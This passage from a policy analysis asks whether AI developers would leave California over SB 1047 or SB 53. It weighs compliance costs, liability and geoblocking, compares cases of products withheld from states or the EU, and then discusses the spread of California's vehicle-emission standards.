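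- **A** is the avoidable compliance cost, the part of the cost of obeying the law that the company would save by withdrawing. Work it would do anyway, for another government or by its own choice, does not count.
- **L** is the expected liability that withdrawal removes. To find it, the company multiplies each possible penalty or judgment by its yearly probability, adds up the results, and subtracts the liability it would still face after withdrawing.
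- **M** is the lost California margin: revenue from Californian customers minus the costs that would disappear with them, mainly the computing power that answers their requests. The cost of training stays out of the sum, because the company would train the model for its other customers anyway.
- **B** is the cost of identifying and blocking Californian users.
- **N** is the margin lost on customers elsewhere who leave because the product no longer works in California.

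The formula assumes that withdrawal ends the company's duties. This assumption favours the opponents of SB 1047, since the bill would still have applied to a developer headquartered in San Francisco. Withdrawal might not end every duty under SB 53 either.

### An illustrative example

Suppose a developer earns $10 billion a year in the United States, gets one seventh of it from California, and keeps half of its revenue as margin. These are round, illustrative figures. By withdrawing from California, the developer would give up about $1.43 billion a year in revenue, and with it about $714 million in margin. Suppose also that withdrawing would save $20 million a year in compliance costs, that blocking Californian users would cost nothing, and that no customers elsewhere would leave. Withdrawal would then pay only if it also removed more than about $694 million a year in expected liability.

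One seventh is roughly California's share of the American economy. Its share of spending on AI may be higher, because so many software companies are there, which would make withdrawal less attractive. The 50% margin is more doubtful, since running large models is expensive. With a margin of 20%, the company would have $286 million at stake, and withdrawal would pay if it removed more than $266 million of liability. That threshold is much lower, but it is still a very large sum to expect to pay every year.

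SB 53 imposes its fullest set of duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. If a company just above that line earned all its revenue in the United States, its California margin would be about $36 million under the original assumptions. National Law Review reports that the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so the company would have to expect more than 30 maximum penalties a year before withdrawal made sense. SB 1047 is a harder case because it put no limit on damages.

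### Published estimates of compliance cost

The $20 million in the example is generous by the standards of the published estimates, which come from both supporters and critics of regulation.

The most detailed estimate is The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), which priced the European Parliament's draft rules for general-purpose AI models. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, the think tank assumed that five extra employees on San Francisco salaries would spend just over five months on internal tests, costing about €644,000. It added €410,000 for outside evaluation, pessimistically assuming that nine in ten models of this size would fail the first time and need a second round. Documentation and a quality management system added €360,000. The total is about €1.4 million per model, or 0.07% of the investment needed to build it.

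That percentage depends on a very large denominator, nearly €2 billion of investment, most of it for buying chips and other hardware outright. SB 1047 would have applied to models that used as little as $100 million of computing power at rental prices, and a compliance cost of €1.4 million is about 1.5% of that. The Future Society's estimate also leaves out the computing power for the tests, any delay to the launch, and lawsuits. The group used the result to argue for stricter European rules. It later supported SB 1047, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

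An estimate from the other side of the debate is no higher. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, opposed New York's original RAISE bill, which resembled SB 1047 and at that stage included audits. In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025) used several language models to estimate from the bill's text how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours for the first year and from 280 to 1,600 for each later year. At an illustrative $500 an hour for expensive lawyers, even the highest estimate comes to about $1.4 million.

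Nobody checked those hours against a real company's records, and Rinehart took the wide range as a sign of how unpredictable the law was. In an earlier AEI article, *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US*, he called compliance estimates "notoriously unreliable". His figures are useful mainly because he had no reason to make the burden look small.

The main unknown cost of SB 1047 was the annual audit. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who supported the bill, set up an online prediction market on the audit's price and reported the result in *Guide to SB 1047*. Traders gave an 81% chance that a developer could get an audit for less than $500,000. Mowshowitz acknowledged that very few people had traded, so the figure is little more than an informed guess. He thought the audits were unlikely to cost more than 1% of the cost of a model's training compute, or $1 million for the cheapest model the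 bill covered.

These estimates mostly count staff time and fees. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) distinguish such administrative costs from substantive ones, which arise when a company has to change the product itself. They cite research finding that quality requirements in American nuclear power added 23% to the cost of concrete and 41% to the cost of steel. SB 1047 could also have imposed substantive costs, because it required safeguards against catastrophic misuse and protection against sophisticated hackers, possibly including foreign governments. If those requirements had added 23% to a $1 billion training budget, the developer would have paid an extra $230 million. In the example above, that alone would not justify withdrawal, but it would reduce the liability needed to justify it from $694 million to $464 million.

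O'Keefe and Frazier, who say they are on opposite sides of the debate over AI regulation, also expect many of these costs to fall. AI systems can increasingly run safety tests, draft transparency reports and watch for incidents, although they cannot guard a data centre. Frontier model developers would be among the first to benefit from the savings.

None of these figures measures the cost of SB 53, whose lighter duties should cost less.

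### Work the developer would do anyway

Much of the spending in these estimates would continue after a withdrawal. In the formula, only the Californian extra belongs in A.

Developers were already doing some of the work voluntarily. Anthropic wrote in a July 2024 letter about SB 1047 that 16 companies had promised at a Seoul summit that May to publish safety frameworks, which set out how they would test each generation of models and when they would add protections. Anthropic had applied its own framework to two product launches and considered it "a reasonable burden" for any company able to train a covered model. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, since a law that made its rivals do the same work would cost it relatively little. But the Assembly committee also called the requirements in an earlier version of the bill "not onerous" and broadly in line with procedures that developers already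 claimed to follow.

Opponents could answer that a promise is less burdensome than a law because a company can drop it. If a competitor released a model without careful testing, a developer bound only by its own policy could shorten its tests to keep up. Withdrawal would preserve that freedom, so its value belongs in A. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener presented the law's binding force as an advantage of SB 53, which it said would turn voluntary commitments into "a level playing field".

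A developer that sells in Europe would save little testing or documentation by leaving California, because it would still have duties under European Union law. The EU's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high impact capabilities". That threshold is a tenth of California's, so any model large enough for SB 53 would exceed it too.

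New York will reduce the saving further when its RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The final version has the same $500 million revenue threshold as SB 53 and penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. A company that left California to avoid publishing a safety framework would have to leave New York too, losing a second large market.

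A developer that withheld a model from California would still avoid some costs, because the state's law differs from New York's. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) lists several differences, including California's protections for whistleblowers and its 15-day deadline for reporting incidents, compared with 72 hours in New York. But a company that can report within 72 hours needs no second system to report within 15 days, and the whistleblower rules concern its employees, so withholding a model from customers would not obviously end them. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after his veto, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues called harmonisation between states "critical to reducing compliance burdens on developers", and harmonisation also gives developers less reason to leave any one of those states.

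In August 2024, when developers were deciding what to say about SB 1047, the European duties did not yet apply and New York had no comparable law. The avoidable cost was therefore higher than it is now. It was also higher for SB 1047 than for SB 53, because SB 1047 called for audits and a shutdown capability, which fewer other governments required.

### Liability for a catastrophe

The opponents' best argument concerns L, because SB 1047 capped civil penalties at a share of training costs but set no limit on damages. Damages from a catastrophe could be far larger than any other term in the formula. The developer would have to decide what counted as reasonable care before release, and a court would judge that decision after people had died. The court could compare the developer's safety protocol with those of other developers, so a company might lose because a rival had been more cautious.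 The developer also could not pass the risk on to its customers, because the bill voided contract terms that shifted liability to users.

In the illustrative example, the chance of a judgment needed to justify withdrawal depends on its size:

| Judgment that withdrawal would avoid | Yearly chance at which withdrawal pays |
|---|---|
| $500 million | None: even a certain loss every year is too small |
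| $10 billion | More than about 7% |
| $100 billion | More than about 0.7% |
| $1 trillion | More than about 0.07% |

The first row matches the bill's threshold for cyberattack damage. A careful board might worry about the lower rows. A yearly chance of 0.7% is about 1 in 144, and nobody can show from experience that the risk from a new kind of model is smaller. The table also assumes that the company cares only about averages, and a board that feared bankruptcy might withdraw at a much lower probability. A start-up cannot lose more than it is worth, but Google and Meta were each worth more than $1 trillion in 2024 and had far more to lose.

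However, L includes only the liability that withdrawal would remove. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* points out that developers must already take reasonable care under ordinary negligence law. Victims in other states could sue there whatever California did, and withholding a model from Californians would not stop somebody in Nevada from using it to attack California's power grid. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General sue developers, and it would have required protocols, test records and audits that could be used in court. Those documents would make a careless developer more likely to lose, but they could help a careful one defend itself.

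A developer worried enough about liability to leave California should also consider whether to sell the model anywhere. In the example, its American business earns a margin of $5 billion a year. If it expects more than $5 billion of liability, it should withdraw the model from the whole country. If it expects less, withdrawing only from California pays only if doing so avoids at least 14% of that liability, and the required share rises as the total falls, reaching 69% at $1 billion. In that case, California's law would have to account for most of the company's legal risk, even though people can sue for negligence in every other state too. Fear of liability therefore better explains not releasing a dangerous model at all than releasing it everywhere except California.

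Mowshowitz thought that a company should not release a model if it could not do so while taking reasonable care, and that the purpose of the bill was to prevent such releases. But even opponents who intended to take reasonable care could fear that a court would mistake bad luck for carelessness. Such mistakes are more likely when an industry has few settled standards.

Anthropic would have faced the same unlimited damages. On 21 August it told Newsom that the amended bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain (Anthropic, 2024). Anthropic was judging the bill as a whole, not forecasting its own profits, but it would have been unlikely to reach that judgment if it had expected ruinous liability.

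### Blocking Californians

To withhold a model from one state, a developer has to know which users are in that state. Every device that connects to a website has an Internet Protocol (IP) address, and commercial databases match these addresses to approximate locations. The match is more reliable for countries than for states, because a mobile network or an employer may route traffic through another state. Users can also appear to be elsewhere by using a virtual private network (VPN), which relays their connection through a server in another place.

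Paying customers provide a billing address, which shows where they live but not their current location. The developer would have to decide whether to block a Sacramento resident on holiday in Oregon, a New Yorker at a conference in San Francisco, or both. Many users of free services provide no address.

SB 1047 would have used similar information for a different purpose, requiring operators of large computing clusters to record the identity, means of payment and IP addresses of any customer renting enough computing power to train a covered model. Operators could manage this for a few customers spending many millions of dollars each, but a company whose chatbot has millions of users would have to make a quick automated guess about each one.

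Business customers are the bigger problem. Many buy access through an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests to the model. The developer sees a request from the customer's server, perhaps in Virginia, even if the person using the app is in Fresno. The developer would therefore need contracts requiring these customers to block Californian users. A national bank would then need a second model for its Californian account holders, and might find it simpler to use a competitor's model for everyone.

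These losses belong in N, and they could quickly exceed the cost of the blocking software. In the example, customers outside California provide about $4.3 billion of margin. If 2% of that went to competitors, the developer would lose $86 million, and withdrawal would pay only if it removed more than $780 million of liability. If 10% went to competitors, withdrawal would have to remove more than about $1.12 billion of liability.

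Some Californians would still get around the block. Ordinary customers who did so would hardly affect the developer's finances, but someone who wants to use a model in a cyberattack has more reason than most to hide their location. Blocking would therefore turn away many harmless customers while doing much less to stop the users most likely to cause a catastrophe, so the developer would lose nearly all of M and remove a smaller part of L.

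### Models that anyone can download

The comparison changes for an open-weight model, which its developer publishes for anyone to download. The developer earns no direct revenue from the downloads, so M is close to zero, and even a modest expected liability could outweigh it. The developer also cannot recall the copies, so people can keep using the model for years after the developer discovers a dangerous flaw. A company that hosts a chatbot can respond to such a flaw by switching the chatbot off or adding a filter.

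Like Lofgren, Jon Askonas of the Foundation for American Innovation feared the effect of liability on these developers. Askonas, whom Chamber of Progress quoted on its campaign page, warned of "indefinite liability for any adversarial re-training". The final bill did leave the original developer responsible for many altered copies. Anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning a model had no duties as a developer, so the original company had to take reasonable care to guard against someone else cheaply removing the model's safeguards.

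The bill gave developers some protection from liability by excluding harm to which their own actions had not materially contributed. The section-by-section summary suggests that judges would often have asked whether an attacker could have done the same damage without the model. A developer could defend a release by showing that its model added little to what was already available. That defence becomes harder as models improve, and it would be hardest for the developer of the most capable open model.

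But a developer cannot withhold an open model from one state, because people elsewhere can repost it, and a licence that forbids use in California would not stop them. As Mowshowitz wrote, no model can be "open in Texas and closed in California". The developer has to choose between publishing everywhere and nowhere. It would weigh the liability against the indirect benefits of openness, such as free improvements by outside programmers and pressure on competitors' prices.

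The prediction that developers would stop publishing open models therefore made more economic sense than the prediction that they would block Californians. But losing access to those models would not give a start-up that builds on them a reason to leave the state, because a company in Austin would lose access too. SB 53 creates much less risk of this because it requires disclosure and reporting and caps the penalties.

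### Delayed releases and small developers

A developer can also delay a release in California instead of cancelling it. In the example, three months without any Californian revenue would cost about $179 million in margin. The loss would usually be much smaller, because most customers would keep paying for the previous model. If the new model would have raised Californian margin by 20%, a three-month delay would cost about $36 million.

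A company might accept that loss while it finished its tests or saw how the model behaved elsewhere. Temporary withholding is therefore much more plausible than permanent withdrawal, and developers have delayed some AI products in Europe. Under SB 1047, withholding a model from California would have been most useful to a developer based outside the state, since the ban on unsafe releases would also have applied to a San Francisco company's releases in other states. Neither SB 1047 nor SB 53 required a developer to wait for a government licence, so a company that had completed its work could launch everywhere on the same day.

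Permanent withdrawal is most plausible for a small developer with an expensive model. Under the example's assumptions, the California margin is one fourteenth of American revenue. If complying costs $2 million a year, withdrawing avoids all of that cost, and blocking Californian users is free, then withdrawal pays on cost alone for a company with less than $28 million in American revenue. A start-up could be in that position if it had raised enough to train a covered model but still had few customers. Fixed costs have driven small products out of a market before. O'Keefe and Frazier cite a study which found that Europe's general privacy law led to the disappearance of about a third of the apps on Google's Play Store.

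One change to SB 1047 in 2024 made the bill harder on such companies by removing an exemption that developers could claim before training a model that would be behind the frontier. *Thoughts on SB 1047*, a broadly favourable commentary, argued that the removal would substantially raise costs for some of these developers, apparently without improving safety. Even so, a start-up that left would give up more than its small current revenue suggests, because its investors would be paying for its future customers, many of whom would be Californian technology companies.

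A developer just above the threshold could also have avoided the bill more cheaply by spending slightly less than $100 million on training compute. SB 53 has no such dollar minimum. As computing becomes cheaper, smaller companies will be able to train models with 10^26 operations, and the law will cover them too, although those with revenue below $500 million will have fewer duties.

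## AI products withheld from places with stricter rules

Companies sometimes withhold products from places whose rules they dislike, although withholding a frontier model from California would rarely make financial sense. Lofgren told Wiener that her warning was "not entirely speculative", citing Meta's decision not to release advanced multimodal models (which handle images, audio or video as well as text) in Europe "due to their precautionary rules".

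Lofgren was right that companies sometimes withhold AI products from places with stricter rules, and they have also withheld them from individual American states. But the European rule that Meta blamed was a privacy law, and Meta withheld less than its announcement suggested.

### Meta's models in Europe

In July 2024 Meta said it would soon release a multimodal version of Llama, its family of downloadable models, but not in the European Union. It blamed "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". According to Axios' *Scoop* (2024), Meta's complaint was about the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, not the AI Act.

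That May, Meta had announced that it would train models on public Facebook and Instagram posts. It sent EU users more than two billion notifications offering a way to opt out. In June it had to pause the training on EU data, and privacy regulators then sent it dozens of questions. Meta still planned to release the new model in Britain, whose privacy law is nearly identical to the EU's, so the wording of the law cannot explain the decision to withhold the model from the EU. Meta objected to how long EU regulators were taking to interpret the law. It also said that Google and OpenAI were already training on European data, which suggests that two competitors had found the same law tolerable.

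Axios had reported that the decision might also stop companies outside the EU from offering Europeans services built on the new models. The licence terms for Llama 3.2, released that September, were milder. They denied the multimodal models to individuals living in the EU and companies with their principal place of business there, but let Europeans use products that others had built with them. Nils Durner's *Multi-modal Llama EU availability*, a blog post from the time, records that Hugging Face, a website that hosts models, also blocked downloads from the EU. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, The Decoder reported the same exclusion and the same exception for end users.

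According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, the exception lets a company based outside the EU build a product on a multimodal Llama model and sell it to Europeans, even if developers in its EU office do the work. The company's EU affiliates may not help develop or distribute the product. The restriction therefore hurt European AI companies much more than European consumers.

In April 2025 Meta announced that it would train on EU users' public posts after all, which removed much of the original obstacle. Yet the restriction was still in the FAQ in August 2026, almost two years after it began. By then Meta may have had other reasons for it, such as the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, or it may have had little to gain from changing the terms of a free product. The FAQ's EU section covers only Llama, and Meta's newer models are called Muse.

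A Californian version of this licence could have encouraged some companies to relocate, at least on paper. A San Francisco start-up could have regained access to the model by moving its principal place of business to Nevada without moving its engineers.

But Meta itself would have gained little from such a licence under SB 1047, because its headquarters are in Menlo Park, California, and the bill would have covered its releases outside the state too.

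### Italy, Apple and the gaps in Europe

OpenAI withdrew a whole product, ChatGPT, from Italy in 2023, but only for four weeks. At the end of March the Italian data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' personal data, objecting that it had no legal basis for training on personal data and did not check users' ages. OpenAI then blocked ChatGPT in Italy. It restored access on 28 April, after adding privacy notices, a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training, and an age check. In December 2024 the authority fined OpenAI €15 million. The company appealed and kept ChatGPT available in Italy.

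Apple has delayed AI features in the EU twice, both times blaming the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a competition law that requires the largest technology platforms to give rivals access on equal terms. In June 2024 it postponed three features, including Apple Intelligence, its set of AI tools. In a statement published in TechRadar's *Apple won't bring Apple Intelligence to EU 'over regulatory uncertainties'*, Apple said the law might force it to weaken privacy and security. Apple Intelligence reached American iPhones in October 2024 and European ones about five months later, at the end of March 2025, when the DMA was still in force.

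The second delay concerns Siri AI, the new version of Apple's voice assistant. In June, Apple announced in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) that Siri AI would not be available in the EU on iPhones, iPads, or the watches that depend on those iPhones, but would be available there on Macs and Apple's headset. This difference is good evidence that the law influenced the decision, because the European Commission had designated the iPhone and iPad operating systems under the DMA but not the Mac's.

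Apple said the Commission's interpretation would require it to give any virtual assistant direct access to private data and control over other apps. It had proposed an intermediary program that would let rival assistants use the same features safely, and wanted to phase it in over 18 months while already selling Siri AI. The Commission refused. Its spokesman said the decision to withhold Siri AI was "Apple's and Apple's only" and that the company had merely asked for an 18-month exemption (Chan, 2026, *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*). Both accounts imply that Apple wanted to launch its own assistant before giving competitors equal access.

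The two sides had not settled the dispute by October. Van Genabith (2026) reported in *Siri AI noch mindestens fünf Monate nicht in Europa* that the Bloomberg journalist Mark Gurman estimated a delay of about five months at best. Gurman also thought that Apple was using the delay to put pressure on the Commission. If so, withholding a product may help change the law, a benefit that a simple comparison of costs leaves out.

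Apple can apply that pressure while still selling iPhones in the EU, so it loses revenue only from people who would have bought a device for the missing features. A company whose main product is the model would lose much more by withholding it.

Some gaps in availability may have little to do with regulation. Tech Advisor reported that Google left out Britain and the rest of Europe when it extended Ask Photos, which answers questions about a user's pictures, to over 100 more countries. The report does not attribute the omission to any particular law, and companies often introduce products in stages. A late European launch is weak evidence of regulation's effect unless the company explains the delay or the gap closely matches where a law applies, as with Siri AI.

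### Face recognition in Illinois and Texas

The closest comparisons with what Lofgren predicted are cases where a company withheld a product from a single American state, and the best-documented of these involve biometric privacy laws. Illinois and Texas both require companies to get consent before collecting data on someone's facial geometry. Anyone affected can sue in Illinois, but only the attorney general can sue in Texas.

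In January 2018, Google's Arts & Culture app became the most popular free app in the United States because of a tool that matched selfies with historical artworks. Google did not offer the tool in Illinois or Texas. *Why Google Won't Search for Art Look-Alike in Some States*, a Wall Street Journal story republished by Fox Business, cited a person familiar with the company who attributed the block to those states' biometric privacy laws. Alvaro Bedoya, a privacy expert at Georgetown University, called the block "a very strange decision" because the app already asked for consent.

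Google had not blocked Google Photos in Illinois, although that service also used face recognition and already faced a lawsuit there. Google seems to have accepted the legal risk for an established product but not for a novelty. It also did not appear to have blocked the selfie tool in Washington state, which had a milder biometric law.

Google was more cautious by late 2025. Engadget's *Google's Ask Photos feature isn't available in Texas and Illinois* reported that the company had confirmed it was withholding the feature from both states. Google did not give a reason, but the feature relies on grouping pictures by face, and 9to5Google reported that Google had made face groups unavailable in the two states. By then Google had settled biometric privacy lawsuits in both. The Texas settlement alone cost $1.375 billion, according to DIYPhotography's *Google Pixel 10 Ask Photos Feature Blocked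 in Texas and Illinois*, which also noted that people could do similar photo editing in Google's Gemini app. The timing suggests that expensive litigation made Google less willing to offer face recognition there.

Amazon made a similar choice with Familiar Faces, a feature that lets its Ring cameras recognise visitors. Biometric Update reported that Amazon would not offer it in Illinois, Texas or Portland, Oregon, which restricts private companies' use of face recognition. Two large companies avoided the same two states for the same kind of technology, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

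These cases give opponents of SB 1047 their best evidence. Illinois and Texas together have about 13% of the American population, slightly more than California, so a state's size does not guarantee that companies will offer it everything. Google and Amazon also withheld features from Texas, where private citizens cannot sue, so supporters could not have dismissed the comparison by pointing out that only California's Attorney General could seek the bill's penalties.

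However, Google and Amazon kept selling their other products in both states, so they could drop face recognition and keep nearly all their revenue. Under an AI safety law, a developer could similarly withhold one risky capability, such as operating a computer without supervision, if that capability caused most of its legal exposure. SB 1047 applied to the whole model, so removing a feature for Californians would not have ended the developer's duties, but it might have reduced the risk of harm and therefore of a lawsuit.

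### Services that blocked whole states

The owner of Pornhub has gone much further in response to laws that require pornography sites to verify visitors' ages. It disabled the site in Texas in March 2024 after a federal appeals court upheld the state's law, The Texas Tribune (2024) reported. By January 2025 it had blocked access in 16 states, according to Fortune (2025). A later list of 23 states, which Developments Today's *A widening map of online restrictions* attributes to Mashable, covers about 45% of the American population. Texas is still on the list, although the US Supreme Court upheld its law as constitutional in June 2025.

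Pornhub's experience in Louisiana helps explain why it gave up so much of its market. The site stayed there and verified ages, and the company said its traffic fell by about 80%, according to The American Spectator's *Pornhub Blocks Access in Five States with New Age-Verification Laws*. A site that would lose four fifths of its visitors by complying loses only the remaining fifth by leaving. Neither SB 1047 nor SB 53 required ordinary users to do anything, so complying would not have driven Californians away from a chatbot in this way.

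The social network Bluesky blocked Mississippi on 22 August 2025, after the Supreme Court had allowed the state's age-verification law to take effect. The law covers social media generally and requires parental consent for minors. "As a small team, we cannot justify building the expensive infrastructure", the company told users in a message reproduced by the Mississippi Free Press. Bluesky was objecting to the demands of this particular law, since it accepted age checks elsewhere. It complied with Britain's online safety law, which requires them only for certain content. It also agreed to verify ages in South Dakota and Wyoming while it was still blocking Mississippi, according to the digital rights group EFF (2025).

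Bluesky returned to Mississippi on 8 December for adults who verified their age through an outside service. The state had not changed the law, and Bluesky still refused to build parental consent systems. The block had also been easy to evade. Four of the six Mississippi users the newspaper interviewed had reached the site through a VPN, and another found it worked on her phone's mobile connection.

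Meta, YouTube, TikTok, Snapchat and X stayed in Mississippi, but the newspaper found that none had introduced the required age checks. A large company can remain in a state while it challenges a law in court or waits to see whether anyone enforces it. Waiting is riskier for a small company, which a single large fine could ruin. Bluesky's departure therefore supports the argument that fixed compliance costs fall hardest on small firms, although Bluesky also had little reason to stay, since Mississippi has less than 1% of the American population.

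The clearest AI example of a company leaving a state is the withdrawal of Ash, a chatbot marketed for therapy, from Illinois. The state banned AI therapy in August 2025, with fines of up to $10,000, and Ash's developer told people there that "we've decided not to operate in Illinois", according to AEI. Earkick, a competing mental health app, stayed. It changed its description from "empathetic AI counselor" to "chatbot for self care", according to an Associated Press story in Newsday.

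Illinois had prohibited the service that Ash was selling, so Ash left to obey the law. SB 1047 would have been a comparable prohibition only for a model whose risks the developer could not reduce to a reasonable level. Five more states restricted therapy chatbots in 2026, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026). A company that left each state that passed a new law would lose a growing share of the US market.

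### The cases compared

Companies rarely publish revenue by state or by feature, so the table uses population as a rough measure of the market they gave up. Percentages are shares of the US population.

| Product and place | Legal trigger | Size of market | Duration | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Italy | Privacy regulator's order | 59 million people | Four weeks in 2023 | Returned after OpenAI changed the product |
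| Multimodal Llama models, EU | Dispute over training data under the GDPR | 450 million people, but only developers excluded | September 2024 to at least August 2026 | Restriction remained after Meta resumed training on EU data |
| Apple Intelligence, EU iPhones and iPads | DMA | 450 million people | About five months after the American launch | Launched in 2025 with the DMA still in force |
| Siri AI, EU iPhones and iPads | DMA | 450 million people | Still missing in October 2026 | Talks continuing |
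| Google's art selfies, Illinois and Texas | Biometric laws | 13% | From launch; end date unclear | No return reported at the time |
| Ask Photos, Illinois and Texas | Probably biometric laws | 13% | From 2025; end date unclear | Similar editing available in the Gemini app |
| Ring's Familiar Faces, Illinois, Texas and Portland | Biometric laws | Just over 13% | From launch; end date unclear | Cameras still on sale without the feature |
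| Pornhub, 23 states | Age verification | 45% | Since March 2024 in Texas | No return to Texas after the Supreme Court upheld its law |
| Bluesky, Mississippi | Age verification and parental consent | Under 1% | Three and a half months in 2025 | Returned for adults under the same law |
| Ash, Illinois | Ban on AI therapy | 4% | From August 2025; still blocked that September | No return reported at the time |

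The longest absences mostly involve products that earned little in the places where they were withheld. Meta gave its models away, and Google and Amazon withheld single features from customers who could keep using everything else. Pornhub had seen in Louisiana that complying would leave it with little traffic. ChatGPT, the closest of these products to a frontier model that earns money directly, returned to Italy within a month. That is only one case, and the authority there had told OpenAI what to change, but it fits the expectation that a company will try hard to recover a valuable market.

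Clear instructions probably also help bring products back. OpenAI and Bluesky returned once they had found specific changes they were willing to make. Meta complained that regulators could not tell it what the law allowed, and Google faced lawsuits over whose consent it needed before scanning a face in someone else's photograph. SB 1047's "reasonable care" standard was similarly uncertain, whereas a developer can find out fairly easily whether it has met SB 53's publication and reporting duties. The withheld products are therefore stronger evidence for the warnings about SB 1047 than for any similar warning about SB 53.

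In almost every case, the company could avoid the disputed duty by excluding local users, because the duty concerned those users, their data or their devices. None of the companies was based where it withheld the product, so the precedents apply better to a developer based outside California than to one in San Francisco.

Some companies, including Pornhub and Ash, also lobbied by encouraging blocked visitors to contact politicians. A frontier developer could have done the same in California, perhaps by withholding a popular model for a few weeks while the Legislature considered amendments. This might have made sense even if withdrawing the model permanently would have lost money. Its success would have depended on whether users blamed the Legislature or the company, and whether they could switch to a competitor's model in the meantime.

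### Companies that stayed

Nobody can use these cases to estimate how often a strict law leads companies to withhold products. Journalists report that an app has disappeared from a state, but seldom that one has launched there on schedule, so a list compiled from news stories will include too few of the companies that complied.

Several of the same stories mention companies that stayed. Earkick remained in Illinois, and Google and OpenAI kept training on European data after Meta had paused. Meta's text-only models remained available in the EU. If the table also listed every AI product offered in Europe or Illinois since 2018, the withheld products would probably be a small minority.

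News reports also miss some withdrawals. Google confirmed the gap in Ask Photos only after the Houston Chronicle had noticed it. A company may also remove a feature for everyone because one state's law makes it risky, or abandon an idea before announcing it, without customers ever knowing. Studies that count apps before and after a law takes effect, such as those on the GDPR, avoid part of this problem because they include the apps that stayed. So few companies develop frontier AI that anyone can check whether each major release since SB 53 took effect reached Californians at the same time as other Americans.

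## How California's vehicle-emission standards spread

Carmakers have had to meet California's own emission limits since the 1960s, and no major one has stopped selling cars there to avoid them. California is the largest state market for new cars, whereas most products that companies have withheld from places with strict rules earned them little there. Other states and the federal government copied many of California's limits. Supporters of AI safety laws could take this as a sign that a strict rule in a large market is more likely to spread than to drive companies out.

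### The California effect

The political scientist David Vogel named this pattern the California effect, which is also the title of a chapter in Vogel's *Trading up* (1995). The hypothesis is that trade pulls standards up towards those of the strictest places. This is the reverse of a race to the bottom, in which governments weaken their rules for fear of losing business. The flight argument assumes that such a race is the greater danger.

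Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, later worked out when a large market's rules will spread, using the European Union as the main example. The market must be big enough that companies cannot easily give it up. Its government needs the expertise and power to enforce its rules, and the political will to make them strict. The rules must also apply to something that cannot easily move, such as consumers rather than capital. Finally, it must be expensive for companies to make a separate version of a product for the strict market. If all these conditions hold, a company will usually follow the strict rules everywhere.

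The condition about movement matters most for the flight argument. Rules about which cars Californians may buy apply to a market that stays in California, because hardly anyone would move to another state to buy a different car. But if California regulates how a company trains a model, the company can do that work in another state.

A strict standard can spread because companies find it cheaper or simpler to meet it everywhere, or because other governments write it into their own law. Bradford calls the European version of the first kind of spread, through markets, the Brussels effect. Columbia Law School's *The Brussels Effect* contrasts this with rules that spread because political bodies agree to them. A company that already meets the standard everywhere would save little by leaving California. If other governments copy the standard, the company also has fewer places to move to avoid it,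 as long as those governments keep it.

Research on cars supports the idea that standards spread between countries. *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?* found that developing countries tended to have stricter emission standards if they exported cars and parts to countries with strict standards. *Policy Diffusion of Emission Standards* (Saikawa, 2013) studied 129 countries and concluded that governments adopted car standards partly to keep their exports competitive. Both studies rely on statistical patterns, so other causes may explain some of the spread.

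The evidence is weaker for environmental policy in general. Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a ‘California effect’ in US environmental policymaking?*, compared the cost of pollution controls across American states between 1977 and 1994 and found "at best a minor role for California". They measured pollution control of all kinds, so California could still have had a strong effect on car rules. But their result suggests that car rules may have spread for reasons that do not apply to other laws, and one such reason is an unusual federal statute.

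### From one state to two fifths of the market

California began regulating car exhaust before the federal government did. In 1967 Congress barred states from setting emission standards for new vehicles, so that carmakers would not face different rules from state to state, but it exempted California. According to the Congressional Research Service's *California and the Clean Air Act (CAA) Waiver* (2025), the exemption covers any state that had adopted its own standards before 30 March 1966, and only California had.

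To use the exception, California must first determine that its standards are, taken together, at least as protective as the federal ones. It then asks the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to waive the federal ban for those standards. The EPA must grant the waiver unless California's determination is arbitrary, the state does not need its own standards to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions", or the standards conflict with federal requirements on matters such as feasibility and lead time. California has made more than 100 requests since 1967, and the EPA has refused only one outright. It denied a waiver for limits on greenhouse gases in 2008, then granted it the following year.

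The standards apply to new vehicles sold in California, wherever the manufacturer builds them. Under the greenhouse gas rule in *Cal. Code Regs. tit. 13 § 1961.1*, for example, a carmaker had to meet an average emissions limit across the vehicles it "produced and delivered for sale in California", so it could not change its obligations by moving a factory from California to Texas. Because the limit was an average, a carmaker could keep selling some high-emission models if it sold enough cleaner ones.

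California generally does not let residents register a new car that meets only the federal standards, and it counts any car with fewer than 7,500 miles on it as new. Residents therefore cannot avoid the rules by buying a new car in another state, and a carmaker must either meet California's standards or give up most of its sales to Californians.

In 1977 Congress allowed other states to copy California's vehicle-emission standards through Section 177 of the Clean Air Act. A state that already has a federally approved air quality plan may adopt any California standard that has an EPA waiver, without seeking a waiver of its own. It must copy the standard exactly and give manufacturers at least two years to prepare. Carmakers therefore face at most two sets of standards, however many states adopt California's.

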